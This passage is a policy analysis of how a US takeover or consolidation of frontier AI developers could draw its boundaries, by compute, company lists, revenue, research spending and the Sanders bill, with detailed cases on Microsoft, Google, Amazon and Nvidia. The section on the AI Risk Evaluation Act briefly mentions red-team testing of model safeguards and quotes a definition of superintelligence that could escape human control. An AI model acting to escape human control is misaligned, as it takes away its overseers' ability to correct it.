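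A forecast also covers companies that don't intend to build the model in question. Taking over a company for something it could do but hasn't done is harder to defend, in court and to the public. A more reasonable policy would use the forecast to decide which developers need a licence or regular inspection, and would take over a developer only if it started the training run without permission.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

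The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. Like Senator Blackburn's draft, as quoted in the Cairo Review, it refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Compute determines which systems the programme tests, and a particular ability determines when a takeover would be considered.

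An "advanced" system under the bill is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, a slow process for a number that goes out of date so quickly. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, or who takes steps to start a training run. A firm that downloaded and heavily adapted a very large open-weight model would probably count.

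Covered developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The tests would be classified, and in some of them teams as skilled as serious attackers would try to get round a model's safeguards. This addresses several of the problems above, because the government would have the weights and do the measuring. However, the ban on release covers only access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its best model for its own research might also argue that the model was not "for use" in commerce, so the bill did not apply to it.

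The programme would also have to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach "artificial superintelligence", and propose options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation, if it "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it works autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended settings, it matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

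An official could apply the last of these to almost any capable coding model, because "potentially" and "plausibly" are such weak requirements. People would argue much more over the second, for the same reasons they argued over Fable 5.2. The options are due once superintelligence seems likely, so the condition is a forecast with no stated probability or date.

The bill doesn't say which companies the government would nationalise. Its 10^26 threshold only determines who gets tested. If officials wrote their nationalisation option around the developers already in the programme, that threshold would become the boundary, though no one chose it for that purpose. The secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's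 latest action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

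## Drawing the line by company

Officials could use a company test, which selects developers by features such as name, revenue or research spending instead of by measuring their models. Company registers, accounts and tax returns already hold most of this information, so the government could apply the test without putting inspectors inside the labs.

### A list of names

The simplest way to draw the line by company is to use a list, and the White House already has something close to one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised to monitor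 its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee these measures. The accord has no penalties or timetable.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella both attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* later described Nadella as absent, but Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, also places him there. It is unclear why either company didn't sign. Nadella doesn't seem to oppose controls in general, since on 10 October he called for independent audits, incident disclosure and an "emergency brake" on AI agents.

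Personal contacts may have done much to shape the list. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before, where, as Stan tells it, he was sitting next to the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the lunch guests. Afterwards Zuckerberg praised the commitment of "every major American lab", implying that the list was complete, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

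The accord addresses a different group, "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". This arguably includes Amazon and Microsoft, which both train and sell their own models. Read literally, the wording excludes a lab that trains a frontier model and uses it only in-house.

Companies compete to get onto lists like this one because joining requires little of them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August about the rules for frontier models, and that smaller labs were unhappy at being left out. If the government used the same list to decide which companies to absorb, the six signatories would lobby to get off it, and the smaller labs would be relieved that they weren't included. The accord's list is therefore poor evidence of which companies a takeover would cover,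 though officials in a hurry might well start from it. Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, which Hindustan Times quotes, already refers to "Super Intelligence Companies" without defining them.

With a list of named companies, every company knows whether it is covered, and a developer cannot get off the list by shrinking a training run or submitting a weaker model for testing. If the government meant to negotiate a merger with a few willing labs, as Aschenbrenner imagines, it might not need any other rule.

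But a list of companies goes out of date quickly. A list from June 2023 would probably have included Inflection, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft nine months later. It might easily have missed xAI, which Musk announced that July. The legal entities behind the names also change. A takeover law that named xAI would now refer to part of a rocket company, and Musk has since backed a rebrand to SpaceXSI. Britain's 1949 steel bill needed its clause on buyers for much the same reason.

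In the United States, naming companies in a law also raises a constitutional problem, because Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. The 2024 law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it shut out of the country named both ByteDance and TikTok. It also set a general test under which the president could add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary. ByteDance argued that the law was a bill of attainder, but a federal appeals court disagreed because it did not regard the forced sale as punishment. A law that bought named AI companies at a fair price would probably survive the same challenge, though taking their shares without compensation would be easier to call a punishment.

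### Revenue

California's frontier AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers above its 10^26-operation threshold whose revenue, including that of affiliates under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives also use $500 million, and the draft adds a lower tier at $50 million. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the draft, which came out in June, as a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

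The $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms some paperwork, but revenue is a very poor measure of danger. California counts everything a company sells, including sales unrelated to AI. If a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a start-up with none each trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, only the supermarket chain would face the heaviest duties.

Revenue also arrives late. Amodei has said that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) went from nothing to about $100 million during 2023, to about $1 billion by the end of 2024, and to $9 billion or more by the end of 2025. If it grew at a steady rate through 2024, Anthropic's revenue for that calendar year was

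$100 million × (10 − 1) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $390 million

Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below $500 million, so a test based on the previous calendar year's revenue would have excluded the company throughout 2025. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, one of three models that Epoch AI estimated were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The test would have first covered Anthropic in January 2026, when its annualised revenue was about eighteen times the threshold. The House draft's lower threshold of $50 million would have covered it about a year earlier, but still with a lag.

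xAI, the other developer above 10^26 in mid-2025, shows why an aggregation rule matters. Its own sales in 2024 were small. But Musk also controlled the social network X, whose advertising brought in far more than $500 million, so a test that counted affiliates would have included xAI. This is a good result that came about by accident. Had Musk never bought Twitter, the same lab with the same chips might have been outside.

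### Research spending

A developer has to spend money on research before it can sell anything, so spending should reveal a new lab sooner than revenue does. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, make this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025). They want regulators to focus on the large companies that build the most capable systems, instead of on individual models or how customers use them. They favour a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, and give $1 billion as an example.

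They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to what a system can do, and that many of the dangers aren't tied to any one model. A lab can fail to stop spies from stealing its research secrets, or use an unreleased system internally without enough supervision. Rules for the whole company can address these failures, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank as well as its individual loans. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups, universities and firms that only use AI.

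The second of these points is stronger for a takeover than for regulation. The government would absorb an organisation, including its staff, chips and unfinished work, so it makes sense to choose companies by features of the organisation. A lab's unpublished methods may matter more to a race than any model it has released.

The usual criticism is that a company's size is a poor measure of the danger it poses. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues considered generic developer-based thresholds undesirable, because a small company can train a powerful model and a large, established one can train a modest one. Spending is a better measure than head count, but it favours imitators, because imitation is cheaper than discovery and an imitator could stay under a billion dollars. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million.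 That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which a spending test would count, so DeepSeek would have looked much larger under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule than under a rule based on the cost of one run.

A billion-dollar threshold is also far too high for a project meant to end a race. At the rental price assumed earlier, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million, so a developer could do seven such runs a year and stay just under the threshold. A $250 million threshold would leave room for only one, plus $110 million for staff and experiments, but it would also cover many more companies whose research has nothing to do with general-purpose models.

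Officials would have to separate a company's spending on AI research from its other spending. American tax law defines research spending, and companies already report it, but the law has no category for AI. A carmaker developing self-driving software could easily spend over a billion dollars a year on neural networks, and so could a large social network that uses them to choose advertisements. Officials would also have to decide how to value the chips that a cloud company lends a start-up in return for shares, and the shares a lab gives its researchers as pay, which can be worth more than their salaries. If the rule ignored both, a lab could do a great deal of research while reporting little spending.

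Auditors are used to arguing about ordinary accounting problems like these, but settling them would take longer than a consolidation could tolerate. A company that disagrees with the Treasury about a research tax credit can spend years in court while it carries on with its business.

### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, is the closest thing in Congress to a definition of which AI companies a takeover would cover. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would not merge any companies, but it defines a class of AI companies and would give the government half of each. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the targets as "the largest" AI companies and complains of "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs", but the bill's definitions are much broader. Roll Call's *Sovereign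 wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

The bill would make companies pay a tax in newly issued stock, enough to leave the Treasury with 50 per cent of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The Treasury would get the same proportion of every class, including any with extra votes that founders use to keep control. If the company later issued a million shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue another million to the Treasury. A company that failed to file a return would owe $1 million, and underpaying would raise the government's claim to 60 per cent.

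With exactly half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. This fits Sanders's stated aim of letting the public say no. The government would also get the board seats its shares entitled it to.

The $200 million line applies to corporations and partnerships and counts only gross receipts from the bill's four kinds of AI activity. Unlike in California, the supermarket's grocery sales would not count. The bill doesn't adjust the figure for inflation or growth. A company whose AI receipts started at $30 million and doubled every year would cross the line in three years.

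The bill covers any business "engaged in activities related to" one of the four kinds, and the words "related to" could bring in a builder or an electrical contractor with a few big data-centre contracts.

- An AI data centre is a site that runs or develops AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. This is better than a limit on power alone, because AI chips are hot and densely packed. It would still include a large bitcoin mine that sinks its machines in cooling fluid, as some do.
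- Computing infrastructure covers chips and products that contain them, such as servers, networking gear and storage, if they "will be used" in an AI data centre or to train or run models at scale. The seller therefore has to know what the customer will do with them.
- AI services means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. "Distributing" may well include a software company that builds its product on another developer's model and has never trained one.
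- Advanced robotics covers machines that use AI to work at least partly without direct human control, in commerce or industry. It has no compute threshold, so the model inside the robot can be tiny.

The Treasury secretary, together with the Commerce secretary, must adjust the 10^25 figure every year for more efficient training methods, to "maintain equivalency" with 10^25 operations. This most naturally means that the number should fall. At the halving rate assumed earlier, it would be 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. Developers are also making their runs larger, so before long nearly every company that sells a general-purpose model would be above it, and only the $200 million limit would determine which of them were covered.

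The bill's receipts test counts companies as one if the tax code treats them as a single employer, which broadly means that the same owners hold more than half of each. Two sister companies with $120 million each in AI receipts would both be over the threshold. So would a lab with no sales, if its majority owner had large enough AI receipts. The rule does not include minority investors, so a lab in which three technology giants each held 30 per cent would count on its own.

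The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the 90-day deadline for structural separation. Besides limiting ownership, lending and shared directors, the bill forbids a covered company to enter a joint venture with a company outside the definition. No entity "engaged in any business other than" the AI business could hold a covered company. The bill doesn't define "hold". If owning a few shares is enough, the rule would force out pension funds and every technology company with a stake in an AI lab, but those investors could stay if it means control. The tax would apply only to the separated company, and it would fall due after 90 days even if the split was unfinished.

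Under the bill, any business that bought more than about $30 million a year of AI data centres, infrastructure, services or robotics would have to tell the Treasury what it bought and from whom. The government could then find covered companies through their customers instead of relying on the companies to come forward. The bill also has rules against re-incorporating abroad.

The table applies the bill to four organisations. The robot maker is hypothetical, with sales of $300 million from warehouse robots and $100 million from ordinary conveyor belts.

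| Organisation | Covered activity | AI receipts above $200 million | What it would have to split off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI services | Yes | Little | Government takes half |
| Nvidia | Computing infrastructure, AI services | Yes | Chips for games and other non-AI uses | Government takes half |
| Robot maker | Advanced robotics | Yes | Conveyor belts | Government takes half |
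| Private research university | Perhaps a data centre | No | Nothing | Left out |

OpenAI is the only one of the four that everyone would include. Nvidia is included mainly for its chips, and would be covered even if it had never trained a model. The robot maker would be covered even if it had bought all its software from another company. If its robot sales were $190 million, it would not be covered, whatever its robots could do.

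The university stays out because it doesn't sell enough. If it did, by renting out a huge computing centre, it would have to separate the centre from the rest of the university within 90 days, and the Treasury would be entitled to half the stock. But a nonprofit corporation normally has no stock, so the Treasury would get nothing. The tax has the same problem with any developer that operates as a nonprofit.

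The breadth makes sense as a way of sharing wealth. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies covered are worth $14 trillion. That is more than fourteen times Anthropic's valuation in June, so most of the money would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the largest technology companies. The promised payment of over $1,000 a person also depends on including them. A half stake in Anthropic at its June valuation, paying out 5 per cent a year, would give each American about $70.

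The bill would be nearly useless for ending a race, because the new commission that holds the government's votes could not use them in any way that coordinates competitors or has that effect. The commission could try to block a dangerous training run at OpenAI, but if it also blocked the same kind of run at Anthropic, both companies' lawyers would call that coordination, and they might be right. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", but slowing one company at a time mostly helps the others. A government that used the bill's definitions for a consolidation would first have to drop the ban on coordination.

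### Laboratories with money and no sales

Any revenue test leaves out a developer that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It raised $1 billion that September, and another $2 billion by April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It has said very little about what it trains.

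At the rental price and utilisation used earlier, $3 billion would pay for about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 200 times the bill's threshold for a model. The company can't spend everything on chips, but it has more computing power for research than its size suggests. Sutskever argued in late 2025 that larger rivals have to use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their lead in research computing is much smaller than their lead in funding.

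Two other American start-ups raised similar sums in 2025. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July. Its first product was a tool that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, and it now trains its own, including Inkling-Small. Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October to train large open-weight models. Both companies have something to sell, or soon will, so they may eventually cross the bill's $200 million threshold, but the bill doesn't cover them until they do.

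Sanders's drafters seem to have thought about pure research labs, which makes the gap stranger. The bill borrows a definition from the tax code under which research counts as a "trade or business" even if it earns nothing. Safe Superintelligence would therefore be in the AI business as soon as it developed a model above 10^25 operations. It would stay out only because the next line asks for $200 million in receipts, and money from investors is not a receipt. (Interest might be, since $5 billion in the bank at 4 per cent earns $200 million a year, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI business, and a lab would argue that its savings account isn't one.)

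Under the bill's reporting rule, a lab that bought more than about $30 million of AI chips in a year would have to report the purchase. The Treasury would then know which companies without revenue were spending heavily on AI hardware, but the bill would give it no power to do anything about them.

A revenue test would miss labs that sell nothing, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the consolidation. If the aim is to share profits, the government loses little at first and can take its half when sales begin, although half of Safe Superintelligence was already worth $16 billion on paper in 2025. If the aim is military access, a lab with nothing to sell probably has nothing the armed forces need yet. If the aim is to end a race, the gap could defeat the purpose, because a new lab with no customers could work undisturbed for years. Such a lab would attract both researchers who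 refused to join the project and investors looking for somewhere to put their money.

A spending test would find these labs only after they had started spending, but money raised is an earlier sign. Companies that sell shares privately in the United States generally have to file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, giving the amount sold, within 15 days of the first sale. A rule requiring officials to examine any AI developer with more than $500 million in outside funding would have covered Safe Superintelligence three months after its founding and Thinking Machines within its first year. It would also cover many companies that raise money to build data centres or sell software and have no plans to train a large model. That is tolerable if crossing the line leads only to an examination, in which officials could ask what the money is for and how many chips it has bought.

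## Cloud companies and chipmakers that also train models

Buying Safe Superintelligence would mean buying little more than a laboratory. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia train models alongside much larger businesses that sell software, groceries, advertising, rocket launches or chips. They also own much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and several own shares in those two labs.

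### What they train, and what else they sell

Microsoft's own models have improved quickly in the past year. In June 2026 it released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, and in October it announced that it had finished pre-training a larger one, MAI-Base-2. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the run used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 3.3 million seconds. If each chip has a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation was the 40 per cent assumed earlier, the run took

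16,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.3 million ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's, and post-training will add to it. Microsoft had no model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 10^25 operations.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees in October that the company's base model was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he meant MAI-Base-2, OpenAI's run would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The claim is weak evidence because Microsoft ran the tests itself, and how well a base model predicts text is only a rough guide to the quality of the finished product. There is clearer evidence that Microsoft plans to keep training its own models. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence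 team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*.

This work is a very small part of Microsoft's business. At $5 an hour per chip, two and a half times the H100 price used earlier, renting the chips for MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $73 million. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* gives revenue of $92.3 billion for July to September, including $33.2 billion from the Azure cloud, $27.8 billion from Microsoft 365 and $5.4 billion from Xbox. Salaries and experiments cost far more than a single run, but even ten such runs would have cost less than 1 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

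Nvidia trains the Nemotron models and publishes their weights. The best of them on the September capabilities index was about 17 months behind the leader. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has also released three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for the Nemotron 3 models. In September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, data and software. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, so the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue and about 18 days of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

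Amazon has sold its own Nova models since December 2024 and released a second generation a year later. It also sells partly trained versions that customers finish training on their own data. Its net sales in 2025 were about $717 billion, including $129 billion from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Anthropic's models as well as Nova.

Google's Gemini models are among the leading AI models. Google DeepMind, the London-based division that develops them, trains them on TPUs, chips that Google designs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. Meta, which makes the Muse models, had revenue of about $201 billion, almost all from advertising. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

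By revenue, all six therefore look like companies with a sideline in AI models. Google, Meta and SpaceX look different when judged by computing power. Their labs, OpenAI and Anthropic are the five that Epoch AI measured.

### Who owns shares in whom

The table lists the main investments that cloud companies and Nvidia have announced in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the related computing contracts. Later share sales have changed the percentages, and some of the money is conditional.

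| Investor | Lab | Investment | Computing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, November 2025 | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by late 2024, $5 billion more in April 2026 | Anthropic to spend over $100 billion on AWS in ten years |
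| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, February 2026 | $38 billion of AWS services, since enlarged |
| Google | Anthropic | About 14% in early 2025, up to $40 billion more from April 2026 | Up to a million TPUs |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, February 2026 | Supplies chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | Supplies chips, through Azure among others |

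If the government bought Anthropic at a fair price, a good part of the money would go to companies that train competing models. If it left Google outside the national project, it would be funding the project's strongest private rival. For example, if Google held 10 per cent of Anthropic and the government paid the June valuation of $965 billion, Google would receive $96.5 billion. That would buy about 2.8 million H100s at $35,000 each, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

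Buying OpenAI would also not give the government sole control of its technology. Exame reports that Microsoft holds a licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under an agreement the two companies updated in April. Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had privately compared its own model with OpenAI's, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. A takeover law would have to cancel the licence and compensate Microsoft, or take over the part of Microsoft that uses it, and even then Microsoft's researchers would remember what they had learned.

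The contracts matter more than the shares to the daily running of a project. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted article, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for the July to September quarter, which would be about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. After absorbing OpenAI, the government would owe those payments and depend on Microsoft's data centres. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that the OpenAI investment added only $207 million to Microsoft's profit of $36.6 billion that quarter. Losing its OpenAI shares would therefore do Microsoft little harm compared with losing OpenAI as a customer.

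A government could take over a mixed company entirely, take only its laboratory, take control of its chips, or leave it in business as a supplier but ban it from frontier training.

### Taking the whole company: Microsoft

If the government took over all of Microsoft, it would get the MAI models, the staff, the data centres, the OpenAI licence and the shares in both labs. This would include all of Microsoft's capacity to train models, except for staff who resigned. Officials would not have to work out which engineers and buildings belonged to the laboratory.

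A government that took over Microsoft would also have to run Windows, Xbox, LinkedIn and the email of many companies and foreign governments. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of services that it has yet to deliver, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on data centres and other capital in the following quarter. The government would have to keep funding this spending every quarter or break promises to customers. European ministries that already worry about relying on an American company might leave quickly if the American government owned it.

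The purchase would cost roughly $4 trillion at October's share price, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. Almost all of that would pay for things that serve no purpose a consolidation might have, except sharing profits. Buying Meta would also raise a political objection, because the state would own Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people criticise it.

Of the six, SpaceX is closest to being a laboratory, since xAI made up a fifth of its value when the two merged. The government also depends on SpaceX to launch military satellites, so some officials might favor taking it over for reasons unrelated to AI.

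### Taking only the laboratory: Google

British ministers could split Guest Keen and Nettlefolds in 1967 because its steelworks had separate buildings, workers and products. Google DeepMind is harder to separate from Google, but the government's gains from doing so would include the Gemini weights, one of the best research teams in the world and any model that team was training at the time.

The first difficulty is the chips. Google uses TPUs to train and run Gemini, to run search and to serve cloud customers, and it can move chips from one job to another. DeepMind has no separate data centre that the government could take over. A separated laboratory would either rent chips from Google, which would then control how fast the government project could work, or take over whole sites and cut off the other users. It would also need Google's chip designers and the engineers who keep very large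 clusters running, most of whom work outside DeepMind.

Data is an even harder problem. What people ask Google's products and how they react to the answers helps the laboratory improve its next model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, describes this as one of several flywheels that turn small leads into large ones. A laboratory cut off from the products would lose that data. If Google kept sending it, a government project would receive the searches and conversations of people all over the world, which courts and foreign governments would probably try to stop.

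Google's products also depend on its laboratory. Gemini is part of its search engine, Android phones and office software. If Google kept a copy of the weights to run these products, the weights could be stolen from two places. If the project ran the model itself, a government agency would handle part of the traffic of the world's largest search engine. This problem is smaller at companies that can change suppliers. Microsoft uses its own MAI models alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, so Excel would survive the loss of Microsoft's laboratory. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that every model is replaceable.

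Key staff could also leave after a takeover. jhallard argues that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a lab at the frontier and one in the middle of the pack, that many of them are already rich, and that they can change employers at will because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. In jhallard's imagined confrontation between the government and Anthropic, three or four important people leave in the first month, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment by someone who knows such labs from the inside, and no government has tested it. Many of DeepMind's researchers work in London under British law. An American statute could transfer the shares in their employer, but Britain could object, and the researchers could go to work for someone else.

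After a carve-out, Google would keep its chips, data, advertising income and thousands of engineers who know how to train neural networks, so it could start again. Meta is the best evidence on how long that takes. Its Muse Spark closed most of the gap with the leading developers in April 2026, although jhallard cites Meta as proof that money can't buy a place at the top, since it had hired leading researchers at very high pay without catching up. Google would start from a much better position than Meta did, so a carve-out without a ban on frontier training might give the government a year before Google caught up.

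A carve-out is easiest soon after a merger. xAI had its own staff and data centres until it merged with SpaceX in February, and officials could probably still identify which parts of the company had belonged to it. The U.S. Senate bill S. 4825 sets a 90-day deadline regardless of how recently a company merged. That might be long enough for SpaceX, but Google seems unlikely to meet it.

### Taking control of the chips only: Amazon

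Amazon seems a natural place to try taking control of only the chips, because it owns a great deal of computing power and its own models are well behind the best. Without owning the hardware, the government could order Amazon to give the project priority on its large clusters and to refuse large training jobs from anyone without permission. If jhallard is right about how fast a lab can repurpose existing data centres, the project would have capacity within weeks, whereas newly ordered chips take months or years to arrive.

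If the government ordered Amazon to hand over computing capacity, most of it would be capacity that other companies use. Amazon's best-known cluster, which had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium chips by late 2025, exists to serve Anthropic. If Anthropic were already in the project, the order would only confirm its existing arrangement. If it were not, the order would stop Anthropic from training there, which might be the aim, but would also interrupt service to Anthropic's customers. Another team might also need months to adapt its software to Trainium, since most labs write theirs for Nvidia's chips.

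Officials would have to run an allocation system covering every big user of AWS. They would decide how much computing power a hospital group may use for medical images and whether a bank's fraud model counts as a large training job. A mistake would usually delay somebody's work, which is much less serious than wrongly taking over a company.

Under an order controlling its chips, Amazon would keep the Nova weights, the Nova researchers and the team that designs Trainium. It would need permission to use its own clusters for a frontier training run, but it could rent from another cloud company unless that company was under the same order. Chip control only works if it covers all the large owners at once. Five orders would cover most of the world's AI computing power, but officials would also need a way to monitor smaller American clouds and foreign ones.

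### Banning a supplier from frontier training: Nvidia

The government could instead leave a company whole and forbid it to train models above some size. Nvidia would be a good candidate because it would lose little. Its data-centre business brought in 93 per cent of its revenue in the October quarter, and it gives its Nemotron models away. The government would remove a competitor to the project at almost no cost and keep a working supplier. It would need inspectors with access to Nvidia's internal clusters, though, because Nvidia has to train fairly large models to test its chips and software.

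Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a partial precedent for restricting what a cloud company can train. According to Suleyman, it barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently and limited the size of the models it could train, until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft seems to have stayed under the limit, but it kept training smaller models, including one on about 15,000 H100s, so it had a team and a method ready when the limit was lifted. Less than a year later, it finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which brought it close to the frontier.

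The contract limiting Microsoft's model training was easier to police than a ban on Nvidia would be, because OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in enforcing it and, for years, Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models instead of its own. A government could give a banned company the same alternative by guaranteeing it access to the project's models at a reasonable price. Nvidia wouldn't need that, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google would.

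The weak point of a consolidation is the training capacity left outside it. At the $35,000 a chip used earlier, 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October quarter would be worth about 30,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it could make that equipment for its own use for roughly $270 million. No other company could equip itself for a frontier run so cheaply, and the equipment would not appear as a purchase in anyone's accounts.

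### Nvidia as everyone's supplier

So far Nvidia has had a good reason to stay behind the frontier, because the leading labs are among its biggest customers. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia is known for working with closed-model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government absorbed those companies, that reason would weaken. Nvidia would have one large American customer for frontier training instead of several, and might well prefer to build up competitors to it. One way it could do that is with cheap open models that run on anybody's chips, which it already makes.

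Absorbing Nvidia would deal with this and would also affect other developers. Whoever owned the company could decide which developers got new chips, and officials could use its order book to find developers that nobody had thought to list. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment in the quarter, while smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly triple their purchases a year earlier.

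Taking over Nvidia would give a government only partial control over AI developers. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips. A government that used Nvidia to pressure its customers would therefore affect OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI most, and could give Google the lead. It would have no control over the millions of chips already in use. Nvidia also designs its chips without making them, and most come from factories in Taiwan. The government would take on Nvidia's supply commitments, which were $390 billion in November, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier.

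The government would also acquire a business that made $65.3 billion of profit in three months by selling the means to train AI models to almost anyone who could pay. To end the AI race, it would have to turn down a large part of that income. Otherwise it would be supplying the competitors in that race, and the Treasury would soon come to rely on the money.

A government that took over Nvidia would also get Hugging Face, assuming Nvidia's purchase of it goes through. When it announced the deal, Nvidia promised that the platform would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Jensen Huang, who made that promise and signed September's White House accord for the company, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after the disclosure of personal conduct that broke company rules, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nothing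 obvious would bind a government owner to keep his promise. Taking over Nvidia would therefore also give the government a large power to decide which of the site's more than three million models, many of them foreign, the public may download.

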